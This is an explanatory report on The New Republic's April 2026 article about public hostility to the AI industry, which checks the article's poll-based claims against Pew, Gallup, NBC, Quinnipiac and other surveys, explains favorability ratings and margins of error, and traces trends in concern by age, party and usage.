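# The New Republic's April 2026 article on public hostility to the AI industry

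## What did The New Republic say?

In late April 2026, the American magazine The New Republic published *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It*, an online article about hostility in the United States toward artificial intelligence and the companies that build it. Its writer argued that a populist backlash against AI was growing fast, and that the industry had helped cause it through the way its leaders talk. As evidence, the writer cited opinion polls, two violent attacks that month and a series of canceled data center projects.

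Leaders of the American progressive movement founded The New Republic in 1914, and the magazine still covers politics and culture from the left. It prints ten issues a year and publishes online every day. It had often criticized AI before the April article. In March, it ran a piece by Luke Barnes about chatbots and violence among children. Another March piece, by Ketan Joshi, compared generative AI, the kind that produces text and images on request, to fossil fuels, because both "work", but narrowly and with a lot of nasty side effects.

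The April article is an argument and contains no new findings. As is normal for commentary, the writer presents no interviews or new survey and takes the figures from polls, papers and posts that others had already published. Most of the facts can therefore be traced to other sources.

Ground News, which collects stories from many outlets, dates the article April 24, 2026. By April 25 people were arguing about it on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and frontpage, a site that displays the forum's discussions, has an early copy of the thread. The date April 27 comes from an excerpt on a bioethics website and is too late for the original article.

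Other outlets covered the same subject that month. Eight days before The New Republic's article, Fortune ran a newsletter by Nolan (2026), *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, whose full headline added that the sentiment was starting to turn violent. The day before the article, the news site Axios published a piece on AI companies' apparent indifference to being disliked. The New Republic's article differed from these mainly in the blame it assigned.

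### The argument in order

The article opens with two attacks. On April 10 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Police arrested a 20-year-old suspect the same day, and the article describes a manifesto in which he warned of AI's threat to human existence and called for killing the heads of AI companies. A few days earlier, in Indianapolis, an unknown person fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councilman who supported a proposed data center. A note on the doorstep read "No Data Centers". The writer calls both attacks abhorrent, then turns to the public response, which on social media at least "seemed to revel in it".

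The writer then moved from Instagram comments to polls. Stanford University's annual AI Index, a compilation of data about the field released on April 13, showed that the share of AI experts who were optimistic about AI's effect on jobs and the economy was about 50 percentage points higher than the share of the American public. A Gallup survey from March showed that Gen Z, people born from 1997 to 2012, was growing angrier about AI and less excited by it. The writer read both the polls and the attacks as signs of what the technology journalist Jasmine Sun calls AI populism, the view that out-of-touch billionaires are pushing AI onto a public that does not want it.

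The writer held that violence is never the answer and does not work as a political tactic, but the article's main criticism was of the industry's "tone-deaf public messaging," whose contribution the writer said nobody can ignore. For years, the writer argued, Altman and Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, have alternated between predicting two unappealing futures, one in which AI wipes out humanity with a biological weapon and another in which it takes people's jobs or leaves them with gig work. Such talk may appeal to conference audiences and investors, but in the writer's view it offers nothing to people who face a shaky job market and rising prices for food, housing and gasoline while the top 0.1 percent collect most of the gains.

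The writer adds that the same industry is asking for hundreds of billions of dollars in further investment and for a huge data center building program that raises other people's electricity bills. The writer's example is Virginia, the center of the American data center boom, where forecasters expect household electricity rates to rise by as much as 25 percent by 2030. People might accept such costs if they could see the benefits, but the writer found few to show them. In a February 2026 paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organization, 80 percent of the companies that actively use AI reported no effect on their productivity. A 2025 MIT study found no return from 95 percent of corporate pilot programs. Even in programming, where AI has its best reputation, companies' internal numbers are suspect, according to the machine-learning engineer Han-Chung Lee,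 because staff produce them to meet adoption targets that nobody can properly audit.

The writer granted that AI has "immense and possibly incredibly valuable potential", that ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, and that new technologies usually have a bumpy start. But the writer said the gap between how the companies describe themselves and how ordinary people experience their products had become "a chasm". According to the writer, the results were canceled and delayed data centers, an industry less popular than Donald Trump or ICE (Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that carries out deportations), and now violence against AI leaders.

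The article then describes what the companies have offered. Earlier in April, OpenAI published a white paper on industrial policy. It proposed a public wealth fund through which all Americans would share in AI's growth, stronger social safety nets, and real-time measurement of AI's effect on work. In January, Microsoft promised to subsidize electricity rates and limit water use where it builds, under the name Community-First AI Infrastructure.

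The writer was not persuaded by either. Microsoft's plan includes no independent body to hold the company to it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has put millions into a super PAC that fights state regulation of AI. Super PACs can spend unlimited money on elections but can't give it to candidates. OpenAI was also backing an Illinois bill, Senate Bill 3444, that would shield it from responsibility for large-scale harms its models cause. The article notes in a parenthesis that Anthropic, whose chief executive had been accused of tone-deafness a few paragraphs earlier, opposed the bill. As evidence of a broader pattern, the article cites Ronan Farrow's reporting in The New Yorker that Altman would support a position in public, then drop it when that suited his company.

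The New Republic concluded by demanding "sustained, verifiable action" from the AI industry. It said this might restore trust, but that white papers will not, and neither will speculation about existential risk, meaning the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. The article called for honesty about what the products can do, acceptance of regulation and responsibility even where they cost money, and a real say for communities over data centers. Without such action, it warned, AI populism will keep growing, "as will the potential for violence that accompanies it".

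### Facts, a cause and a forecast

Most of the article's sentences are factual claims that a reader can check, such as what happened at Altman's house, what Gallup measured and whom Brockman funded. The article names Stanford, Gallup, the National Bureau of Economic Research, MIT and Lee as sources, but gives no source for the Virginia forecast or the comparison with ICE and Trump. MIT Technology Review later traced the ICE part of that comparison to an NBC poll from March, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of other outlets' reporting.

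The New Republic wrote that the industry's messaging "has helped to contribute to this reaction", which makes it one cause among several, but did not say how much it contributed. The article seems to describe two ways this happens. Executives frighten people by forecasting extinction and mass unemployment, and they irritate people by saying so little about rent and groceries. To test either explanation, we would need to know whether people who had heard the warnings think worse of AI than similar people who had not, or whether opinion dropped after the warnings spread. The surveys in the article record what people feel and expect, but not why.

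The article also raises higher electricity bills, fear for one's job and disappointing products, each of which could turn people against AI even if Altman and Amodei had never given an interview. Part of the dispute over the article is therefore about whether the industry's problem is its message, which a company can fix by talking differently, or what the message describes. The article closes by demanding action over white papers, which suggests that the writer thought talk would not be enough.

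The New Republic predicts that hostility will grow unless the companies change course, but it gives no deadline or number. It also predicts a growing *potential* for violence, not necessarily more attacks, so a year with few attacks would not refute it. Its prediction of a growing movement is easier to test against later polls, elections and local decisions on data centers.

The headline makes a stronger claim than the rest of the article. The word "hates" appears only in the headline; the body uses "backlash" and "negative attitudes". The "it" that the public supposedly hates is the industry, whereas the Stanford and Gallup figures concern the technology and its effects. Attitudes to the two can differ, since someone can resent OpenAI and like ChatGPT, or the reverse.

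The article describes a firebomb, a shooting, angry commenters and some canceled projects, but no organized peaceful protest, and nobody who got a project canceled by attending a meeting or voting. Such people were easy to find in April. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026), published the day before, reported that within the past week Maine had moved forward with a statewide ban on data centers, and that a \$6 billion project in Missouri had been blocked after voters threw out half the city council over it. Fortune had illustrated Nolan's newsletter with a photograph of an AI protest. The New Republic's writer ended by asking for "real democratic input" on data centers but didn't mention that some towns were already providing it.

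### Ratings, margins and data centers

Comparing the popularity of an industry and a government agency means comparing their favorability ratings. A pollster reads out a list of people, institutions or things and asks whether respondents view each one positively, negatively or neutrally. Net favorability is the positive share minus the negative share. If 30 percent view something positively and 50 percent negatively, its net favorability is minus 20 points, and the remaining 20 percent are neutral or have no opinion. The rating doesn't show how much the subject matters to people when they vote, and it shows how strongly they feel only if the pollster also offers answers such as "very negative".

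Every poll also has sampling error, the chance difference between its result and the true figure that comes from questioning only some people. For a simple random sample, the usual margin of error for a share *p* among *n* respondents is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 respondents and a share near one half, the margin is about 3 percentage points either way, and about 95 in 100 such samples will land within that distance of the true figure. With 250 respondents, a plausible number for one age group in a national poll, the margin is about 6 points.

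Net favorability has a larger margin of error than the shares used to calculate it, because a person who moves from positive to negative lowers one share and raises the other. In the example above, a sample of 1,000 gives a margin of more than 5 points on the net figure of minus 20. Two subjects whose net scores differ by two or three points may therefore be ranked in the wrong order by chance. These margins do not cover other sources of error, such as a leading question or a group of people who never answer the phone.

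A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software, including AI. Companies use data centers to train AI models and answer users' questions, and the computers need large amounts of electricity to run and stay cool. A zoning dispute in Indiana can therefore matter to an AI company in San Francisco. Axios reported in *An AI hate wave is here* (May 2026) that computing power is the AI labs' most valuable resource and that local resistance had begun to limit their access to it.

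### What the first readers made of it

The Hacker News thread had 164 points, the forum's measure of readers' approval, about an hour after someone posted the link. The commenters in the copy on frontpage mostly agreed that people dislike the industry, and they gave various reasons. Several blamed executives who had spent years promising to eliminate jobs and then cited AI when they laid people off. Others brought up the use of copyrighted work without permission, the electricity that data centers consume, and the price of computer memory, which demand from AI had driven up, angering people who play video games. These are the first reactions of a technically minded crowd and don't show what the public thinks. But many of the commenters evidently work with the technology, and some described having to fake enthusiasm for it in front of their bosses. One recalled a company presentation in which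 the speakers said that 93 percent of people were excited about AI, based on a survey of the audience at an AI conference.

A smaller part of the thread was about remedies. One reader proposed a tax on AI use to pay for a universal basic income. Another replied that the usual American proposal, \$12,000 a year per person, would cost about \$3 trillion and still not replace a \$60,000 salary.

A few readers criticized the article itself. One called the title clickbait and said the piece used people's dislike of AI as a pretext for covering an act of violence, when the real story was a young man who had thrown his life away instead of turning to peaceful activism. Someone replied that peaceful means do not work. The sharpest objection was to the verb in the headline. This reader called "The X industry is discovering" a stock phrase that people use without much thought, and said nothing in the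 text supports it, since the writer never argues that anyone in the AI industry was unaware of the hostility or failed to expect it. Another commenter countered that companies about to sell shares to the public presumably do not want the public to hate them, and that their choice to market their products through fear had backfired.

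## Do the article's polls show that the public hates AI?

Whether the polls show that the public "hates" AI depends on what the pollsters asked and how many people chose the harshest answer. The pollsters finished interviewing for all three sets of figures in The New Republic before the attacks of April 2026.

### Experts and the public in 2024

The gap between experts and the public that the article took from the AI Index is based on data from 2024. Among experts, 73 percent were positive about AI's long-term effect on jobs and 69 percent about its effect on the economy, compared with 23 and 21 percent of the public. The opinion chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* credits these numbers to the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization. The public's answers were 20 months old when the article appeared.

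Pew got these results by surveying 5,410 adults from August 12 to 18, 2024, according to *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). The adults belong to Pew's American Trends Panel, a standing group that it recruits by drawing home addresses at random, so nearly every adult in the country has some chance of being included. Pew then weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on gender, race, education, party and other traits.

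Experts are harder to sample because nobody keeps a list of them. Pew compiled one from the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024, looked up their email addresses and invited those who lived in the United States to an online survey. Between August 14 and October 31, 1,013 people answered, after confirming that their work or research involved AI. The conferences covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as engineering, so the experts include people who don't build AI models.

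Pew did not weight the experts' answers because there is no census of AI experts to weight them against, and McClain and colleagues caution that the results represent only those who replied. Among the experts, 63 percent of men expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, but only 36 percent of women did, so a list with more women on it would probably have produced a smaller gap between experts and the public.

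The jobs question was also narrower than the article makes it look. Pew asked what AI would do to "how people do their jobs". An accountant who expects software to take over the dull parts of the work could answer "positive" and still expect firms to hire fewer accountants. Stanford HAI kept Pew's wording in the body of the chapter but shortened it to "on jobs" in the list of highlights, and The New Republic used the short form. The article added that nearly two-thirds of Americans expected fewer jobs, which makes it look as if experts thought AI would be good for employment.

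When Pew asked how AI would affect the number of jobs, experts who expected fewer jobs outnumbered those who expected more by about two to one (39 percent to 19 percent). Among the public, 64 percent expected fewer and 5 percent expected more. The 25-point gap between experts and the public on job losses was half the size of the gap that the article quoted. Experts were more pessimistic than the public about some occupations. For example, 62 percent of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 percent of the public.

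Low optimism is also much milder than hatred. Respondents could answer that AI's effects would be equally good and bad, or that they weren't sure, so the 77 percent who did not call its effect on work positive include many with no firm view. McClain and colleagues report similarly mixed answers about people's own lives, with 43 percent of the public expecting AI to harm them personally, 24 percent expecting it to benefit them, and a third unsure. Forty-four percent expected AI to have a good effect on medical care.

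The article used old data, but newer polling supports the same point about public pessimism. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 16 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, 40 percent expected a negative effect, and 31 percent expected equally positive and negative effects. In August 2024, 17 percent had expected a positive effect on the United States. However, a one-point change in 18 months can't by itself show a "rapidly growing" backlash.

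### Anger and curiosity among young people

Gallup's survey was much more recent and included direct questions about emotions. Gallup conducted it with the Walton Family Foundation, which funds education projects, and GSV Ventures, which invests in education companies. The New Republic said the survey was released in March, but the interviews ended on March 4 and the results came out on April 9, the day before the attack on Altman's house.

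Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,572 people aged 14 to 29, which began on February 24. Most of the adults belong to Gallup's randomly recruited panel, and Gallup reached the 695 youngest respondents through parents on the panel. The margin of error for the whole sample is 3.6 percentage points. Respondents read "Artificial intelligence makes me", followed by an emotion, and chose one of five answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The table gives the percentage who agreed or strongly agreed.

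| Emotion | All, 2026 | Change since 2025 | Daily users, 2026 | Never use AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 49 | no comparison | 69 | 28 |
| Anxious | 42 | about the same | 28 | 60 |
| Angry | 31 | +9 points | 18 | 59 |
| Excited | 22 | −14 points | 44 | 4 |
| Hopeful | 18 | −9 points | 38 | 2 |

The New Republic quoted the figures for excitement and anger correctly. It didn't mention that curiosity was the most common feeling or that anxiety had held steady, but it also left out the fall in hope, which would have helped its case. The changes are too big to be chance, because sampling error would rarely produce a shift of more than 5 points between the two years if the 2025 sample was about as large as the other year's.

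Among people who use AI every day, excitement fell by 18 points and hope by 11, but anger and anxiety stayed about the same as in 2025. The rise in anger must therefore have come from people who use AI less often or not at all. Among the 19 percent who never use it, 59 percent said it makes them angry. Gallup's figures don't show whether anger keeps these people away from AI or whether they are angry because they know it mainly from bad news and from seeing others use it for homework.

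The rest of the survey suggests that they worry about school and work. Eight in ten thought it at least somewhat likely that AI tools would make learning harder in the future. Among those with jobs, 48 percent thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the benefits, while 15 percent thought the reverse. Gallup reported no questions about AI companies or the people who run them.

Nearly a third of the 14- to 29-year-olds polled said that AI makes them angry. That is a remarkable share, and it is the article's best evidence for a word as strong as "hates". But more than two-thirds did not say so, and this age group does not represent the whole public.

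### Is AI less popular than ICE and Donald Trump?

The NBC News poll behind the ICE comparison also includes a rating for Trump. The polling firms Hart Research Associates and Public Opinion Strategies interviewed 1,000 registered voters for NBC News (2026) between February 27 and March 3, most of them by cellphone and about three in ten through an online survey sent by text message.

The pollsters gave voters the names of 14 people, groups, places and other subjects in random order. Voters rated their feelings toward each as very positive, somewhat positive, neutral, somewhat negative or very negative. These are the results, in percent, for the three that The New Republic compared:

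| | Positive | Neutral or unsure | Negative | Of which very negative | Net favorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 26 | 28 | 46 | 22 | −20 |
| ICE | 38 | 6 | 56 | 47 | −18 |
| Donald Trump | 41 | 6 | 53 | 47 | −12 |

AI has the lowest net favorability of the three, but it trails ICE by two points, which is less than the margin of error for either score. The margin of error for a net score is 1.96 × √((*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²)/*n*), where *a* is the positive share, *b* the negative share and *n* the number of respondents. For AI that is 1.96 × √((0.26 + 0.46 − 0.04)/1,000), or about 5 points either way. For ICE it is about 6.

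Since the same voters rated both AI and ICE, the margin of error for the gap between the two ratings depends on how strongly voters' answers were correlated. The margin would be nearly 8 points if the answers were unrelated, and about 3 if they matched as closely as the totals in the table allow. The gap is smaller than either margin, so the poll can't show whether AI or ICE is less popular. The comparison with Trump is stronger, because that gap of 8 points just exceeds the margin for unrelated answers.

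Net favorability also hides differences in how people feel about AI, ICE and Trump. The share of voters who viewed AI negatively was 10 points lower than for ICE and 7 points lower than for Trump. AI's net rating was still low because fewer voters viewed it positively, and only 5 percent felt very positive about it, against 26 percent for ICE and 29 percent for Trump. More than a quarter of voters were neutral or unsure about AI, while almost everyone had taken a side on the other two. Among voters who had taken a side, AI still rated lowest, with 36 percent positive, compared with 40 percent for ICE and 44 percent for Trump. But if "hates" means feels very negative, more than twice as many voters hated ICE as hated AI, and the same was true of Trump.

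ICE was also less popular than usual when voters compared it with AI. Its net favorability was minus 11 in NBC's October 2025 poll and fell 7 points over the next five months.

The other scores on the list make a low net score look less damning. The Democratic Party scored minus 22, two points below AI, yet 50 percent of voters in the same poll wanted Democrats to control Congress and 44 percent wanted Republicans to. So people can dislike something and still want more of it than they have. The same may be true of AI, since 56 percent of these voters had used a tool such as ChatGPT in the previous two or three months. But NBC News also found that 57 percent thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34 percent thought the opposite, so their low rating of AI was not an artifact of the rating scale.

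NBC's pollsters asked about "AI, that is Artificial Intelligence", not the AI industry, but The New Republic used the result to describe "an industry that is less popular than ICE or Donald Trump".

### What people think of the companies and their leaders

Other pollsters have asked about the companies, usually whether people trust them. In its February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center asked how much confidence people had in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Fifty-nine percent had little or none (38 percent answered "not too much" and 21 percent "none"), the same total as in August 2024. Only 8 percent had quite a bit or a great deal. Also in 2024, 60 percent of AI experts at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in the companies, compared with 39 percent of those who worked in business.

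So a majority of Americans distrust the industry on this point. They trust the government even less, since 67 percent had little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively. Some of the distrust of AI companies may be distrust of large institutions in general.

*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), from the polling company Morning Consult, ranks 198 categories of brands by how many people distrust them, counting only people who know the brand. AI had the tenth-highest distrust, at 25.5 percent on average. Tobacco had the highest, at 32.2 percent. Dating apps, sports betting and cryptocurrency were also distrusted more than AI, and social media ranked just below it.

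But more people trusted the leading AI brands than distrusted them. In March and April 2026, on average, 25 percent of all adults trusted each brand, 17 percent distrusted it and 58 percent had no opinion. For OpenAI the figures were 32, 23 and 44 percent. Americans generally rate brands fairly favorably, so a company can be trusted by more people than distrust it and still rank near the bottom. Anthropic gets much attention in the industry and in Washington, but 73 percent of adults had no opinion of it.

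Morning Consult's separate survey of 1,048 adults on May 6 had less favorable results. The share who trusted AI companies to use AI responsibly was 14 points lower than the share who did not. The gap was 18 points for large technology companies, 22 for news organizations and 28 for the federal government. Asked to pick statements they agreed with, 12 percent chose one calling AI companies' leaders generally credible and trustworthy, while 28 percent chose one saying that untrustworthy people run the companies. A majority picked neither, and Laughlin warns that most consumers' opinions of AI brands are still forming.

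Reputations also vary from company to company. In May, Axios (2026) and the Harris Poll published their annual ranking of the reputations of the 100 most visible brands in the United States. Anthropic was 15th and OpenAI 68th. It's hard to describe Anthropic as part of a hated industry when it ranks that high, although its score presumably comes from the minority of people who know it. According to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, most people in Britain have a negative opinion of AI firms, but tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.

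Most Americans are unfamiliar with Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the two executives The New Republic blamed most. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked about them from October 1 to 5, 2026. Its report, *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), put Altman at 13 percent favorable and 22 percent unfavorable, with 65 percent unfamiliar with him. Amodei was at 6 percent favorable and 12 percent unfavorable, with 83 percent unfamiliar. Most people who had an opinion of either man viewed him unfavorably.

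Executives with longer public careers fared worse. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which owns Facebook, had ratings of 27 percent favorable and 53 percent unfavorable. Elon Musk, who owns the social network X and founded xAI, had 36 and 56 percent. A January poll for the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, also found more people against Zuckerberg (49 percent) than for him (34 percent). Both men were controversial before chatbots were, so probably not all of this reflects hostility to AI.

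The most negative results come from an August survey of about 1,000 adults aged 18 to 34 for the business channel CNBC. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that respondents were asked whether they trusted nine executives to act responsibly on AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35 percent. For Altman, 69 percent chose "don't trust", and for Alex Karp of the data-analysis company Palantir, 81 percent did.

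Wilkins's headline, like The New Republic's, presented distrust in a poll as hatred. But it is sensible not to trust someone you barely recognize with a powerful technology. If most adults had not heard of Altman in October, many of that 69 percent probably meant that they had no reason to trust him, not that they loathed him.

### How many people strongly dislike AI?

The claim that Americans lean negative about AI is well supported. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys from 2026, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. He included only surveys that chose respondents at random, because polls that anyone can sign up for are sometimes badly wrong. In all five, negative answers outnumbered positive ones.

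How far negative views led positive ones depended a good deal on the answers available. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37 percent did, which left 52 percent more concerned and 9 percent more excited. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55 percent said harm and 34 percent said good. Quoting only Pew's 9 percent would therefore make AI look much less popular than quoting only Quinnipiac's 34 percent, though both figures are accurate.

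Two polls outside Roser's set found opinion more evenly split. In Laughlin's May survey, 37 percent felt positive about AI, 37 percent negative and 26 percent neither. Navigator Research found 46 percent favorable and 45 percent unfavorable in October, compared with 42 and 51 percent in September. Opinion that shifts this much in a month is probably not strongly held, at least by the people who changed their minds.

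Hatred should show up in the most extreme answers, and around a fifth of the adults or voters in four polls gave such answers, a surprisingly close agreement given that the questions differed. In the NBC News poll, 22 percent felt very negative about AI. In Pew's February survey, 20 percent expected its effect on society to be very negative. Morning Consult found in May that 18 percent felt very negative, and Roser reports that Ipsos found in October that 17 percent called AI "extremely bad" for society.

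A movement against AI would start with many committed supporters and few committed opponents. A fifth of American adults is more than 50 million people, enough to fill comment sections and town meetings across the country. On the other side, only 2 percent of people in the Ipsos survey called AI extremely good for society, and 5 percent in the NBC poll felt very positive about it, though Morning Consult found 18 percent who did.

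"The public hates AI" therefore overstates the views of most Americans, who are worried or unconvinced and in many cases undecided. "The public hates the AI industry" is harder to defend, because polls show that many people distrust AI companies but also that many don't know who they are. A headline saying that most Americans don't trust AI companies to behave responsibly would have been accurate in April 2026 and, by Pew's figures, in August 2024.

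## Is hostility to AI growing while more people use it?

Concern about AI among Americans overall jumped between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly changed since. It has kept rising among young adults, though, and people of all ages have become more likely to expect job losses. The New Republic's phrase "rapidly growing" therefore describes young adults much better than the country as a whole.

Pew's repeated polling is the best way to test the phrase. Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives all six years of results. The last four columns show the share in each age group who were more concerned than excited, and all figures are percentages.

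| Year | More concerned | Equally | More excited | Concerned, 18–29 | Concerned, 30–49 | Concerned, 50–64 | Concerned, 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

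Concern rose by 15 points in five years, and 14 of those points came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. When The New Republic's article appeared, Pew's latest figure was 50 percent, from June 2025, two points lower than in 2023. The 52 percent of June 2026 doesn't show a new rise either, because chance alone can produce a difference of about 2 points between samples of the size Pew used (5,023 people in 2025 and 3,488 in 2026).

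The 2021 figure is slightly less certain than the later ones. Roser notes that Pew began that year's question with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", though the answer options were the same.

### Young adults and jobs

From 2024 to 2026, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39 to 55 percent. Chance would rarely produce a change of more than 7 points, even if Pew had surveyed only 400 young adults each time. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 25 percent in 2021 to 11 percent in 2026.

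The national figure stayed flat because concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2026. They went from being one of the most worried age groups to the least worried. McClain and Park focus on the young and don't discuss this fall, but it is nearly as large as the rise among adults under 30 over the same three years.

The flat average also hides a change in which party is more concerned. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By 2025 the two were level, and in June 2026 more Democrats than Republicans were mainly concerned, by 56 percent to 49.

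Students loudly booed Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, when he heralded the coming of AI in a commencement speech in spring 2026. The economist Paul Krugman describes the scene in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?* and mentions several similar incidents. Booing is poor evidence of what a generation thinks, since a minority can make a lot of noise and some students may have been booing the speaker rather than AI. But Pew's June survey suggests that the students who booed held views similar to those of other people their age.

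Expectations about jobs have worsened more widely. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71 percent of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. The increase was largest among adults under 30, from 61 to 73 percent, but the share also rose among people over 65, from 58 to 63 percent. The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5 percent.

### Why other pollsters found different trends

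An annual survey by Gallup and Bentley University, a business-focused university in Massachusetts, found a different trend after 2023. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Pew found almost no change between 2023 and 2025.

A third pollster, Quinnipiac University Poll, found a sharp rise in the share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The share was 55 percent in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), up from 44 percent in April 2025. Quinnipiac published this result on March 30, less than a month before The New Republic's article. The result was better evidence for a growing backlash than the article's 2024 comparison of experts and the public.

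The polls disagree partly because they asked different questions. Pew asked how people feel about an increase in the use of AI, while Gallup asked them to weigh AI's harm against its good. Someone who has found a chatbot harmless for two years might stop saying that AI does more harm than good and still be uneasy about seeing more of it.

Offering a middle answer can change the trend a poll finds as well as the totals. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52 percent chose in 2026, but Quinnipiac doesn't. If everyone's opinion were scored from 0 (entirely favorable) to 100 (entirely hostile), people would choose "more harm" in Quinnipiac's poll at any score above 50, but might choose it in Gallup's only above 65. If many people then moved from 45 to 55, only Quinnipiac's poll would show a surge in hostility, and if they moved from 60 to 70, only Gallup's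 would. A headline based on just one of the polls could therefore mislead, even though neither pollster made a mistake.

Quinnipiac's figures also suggest that most of the net increase in pessimism came from people who had been undecided, not from those who had been favorable. "More harm" gained 11 points, while "more good" lost 4, from 38 to 34 percent, and the share with no opinion fell by 7, from 18 to 11 percent. Some people no doubt moved in other directions and canceled one another out.

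All three pollsters found pessimism about AI among young people. In Gallup's survey, 30 percent of adults under 30 thought in 2023 that AI did more harm than good, 10 points below the national figure. By 2026 the share was 47 percent, 8 points above the national figure. The share of young adults with no trust at all that businesses would use AI responsibly also rose, from 29 to 41 percent in a single year. Quinnipiac has no comparable trend by age, but in its March poll Gen Z was the generation most likely to expect fewer job opportunities, at 81 percent.

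All three also found that more people expect job losses. The share rose from 73 to 79 percent in Gallup's polling in the year to May 2026, and from 56 to 70 percent in Quinnipiac's in the year to March.

When The New Republic wrote of a rapidly growing backlash, opinion had been getting worse for about a year, at least by Gallup's and Quinnipiac's measures. Gallup's national figure, however, had only returned to its 2023 level, and Pew's had not changed since that year. Comparisons with 2025 therefore show a surge, but the public was about as worried as in 2023, with the worry spread differently among age groups.

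### Polls after the warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81* (September 2026), reported that public attention to the risks of AI surged. If alarming news changes opinion quickly, polls from the following weeks should show a shift.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30 under the same title as the March poll, found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good, which Quinnipiac called "little changed". The share expecting more good stayed at 34 percent.

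In the same poll, 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac gave no earlier result for the question, so the figure can't show that this concern was new. It does show that people can take the danger of extinction seriously without changing their minds about how AI will affect their daily lives.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of 2,140 adults surveyed from September 24 to 28 said AI was developing too quickly. The survey was conducted by AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC. Pew had found 63 percent in February, but its respondents could also answer "not sure", so the comparison is rough. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI's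 development but not stop it.

YouGov did report a fast rise in concern in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from September 18 to 21. Fifty-three percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans. YouGov interviews people who have signed up for its panel, the kind of sample that Roser left out of his comparison. Its result may still be right, because a month of news about risks should change people's answers about risks sooner than their answers about daily life. But Navigator Research found AI's favorability slightly higher by early October than in September, so any drop in general opinion of AI was probably small or brief.

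### Use has risen too

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49 percent of American adults used AI chatbots in February 2026. Pew's figure for 2024 was 33 percent, but the question was different. In 2024, Pew asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, and only asked those who had heard at least a little about chatbots. In 2026, it asked whether people use one now. The change in wording is unlikely to explain such a large increase. The share of adults using ChatGPT rose from 18 percent in 2023 to 44 percent in 2026, with a similar change in the question.

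Most of these people are not heavy users. Twenty-four percent of adults use a chatbot every day, and only 4 percent "almost constantly". YouGov (2026) found a similar pattern in February when it asked about AI more broadly. Sixty-three percent of Americans had used AI at some point, but only 23 percent used it regularly.

OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* of September 29 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide. A person who asks one question a week counts as much in that total as one who works with ChatGPT all day. The total shows how far the products have spread, but it doesn't measure what users think of them.

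Use and hostility did not always rise in the same group at the same time, which makes the pattern less surprising. Pew found that use among all adults increased greatly from 2024 to 2026, while concern hardly increased. Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) reports that Gen Z's use barely changed from 2025 to 2026, with 22 percent using AI daily and another 29 percent weekly. Gallup found that their excitement fell sharply over the same year.

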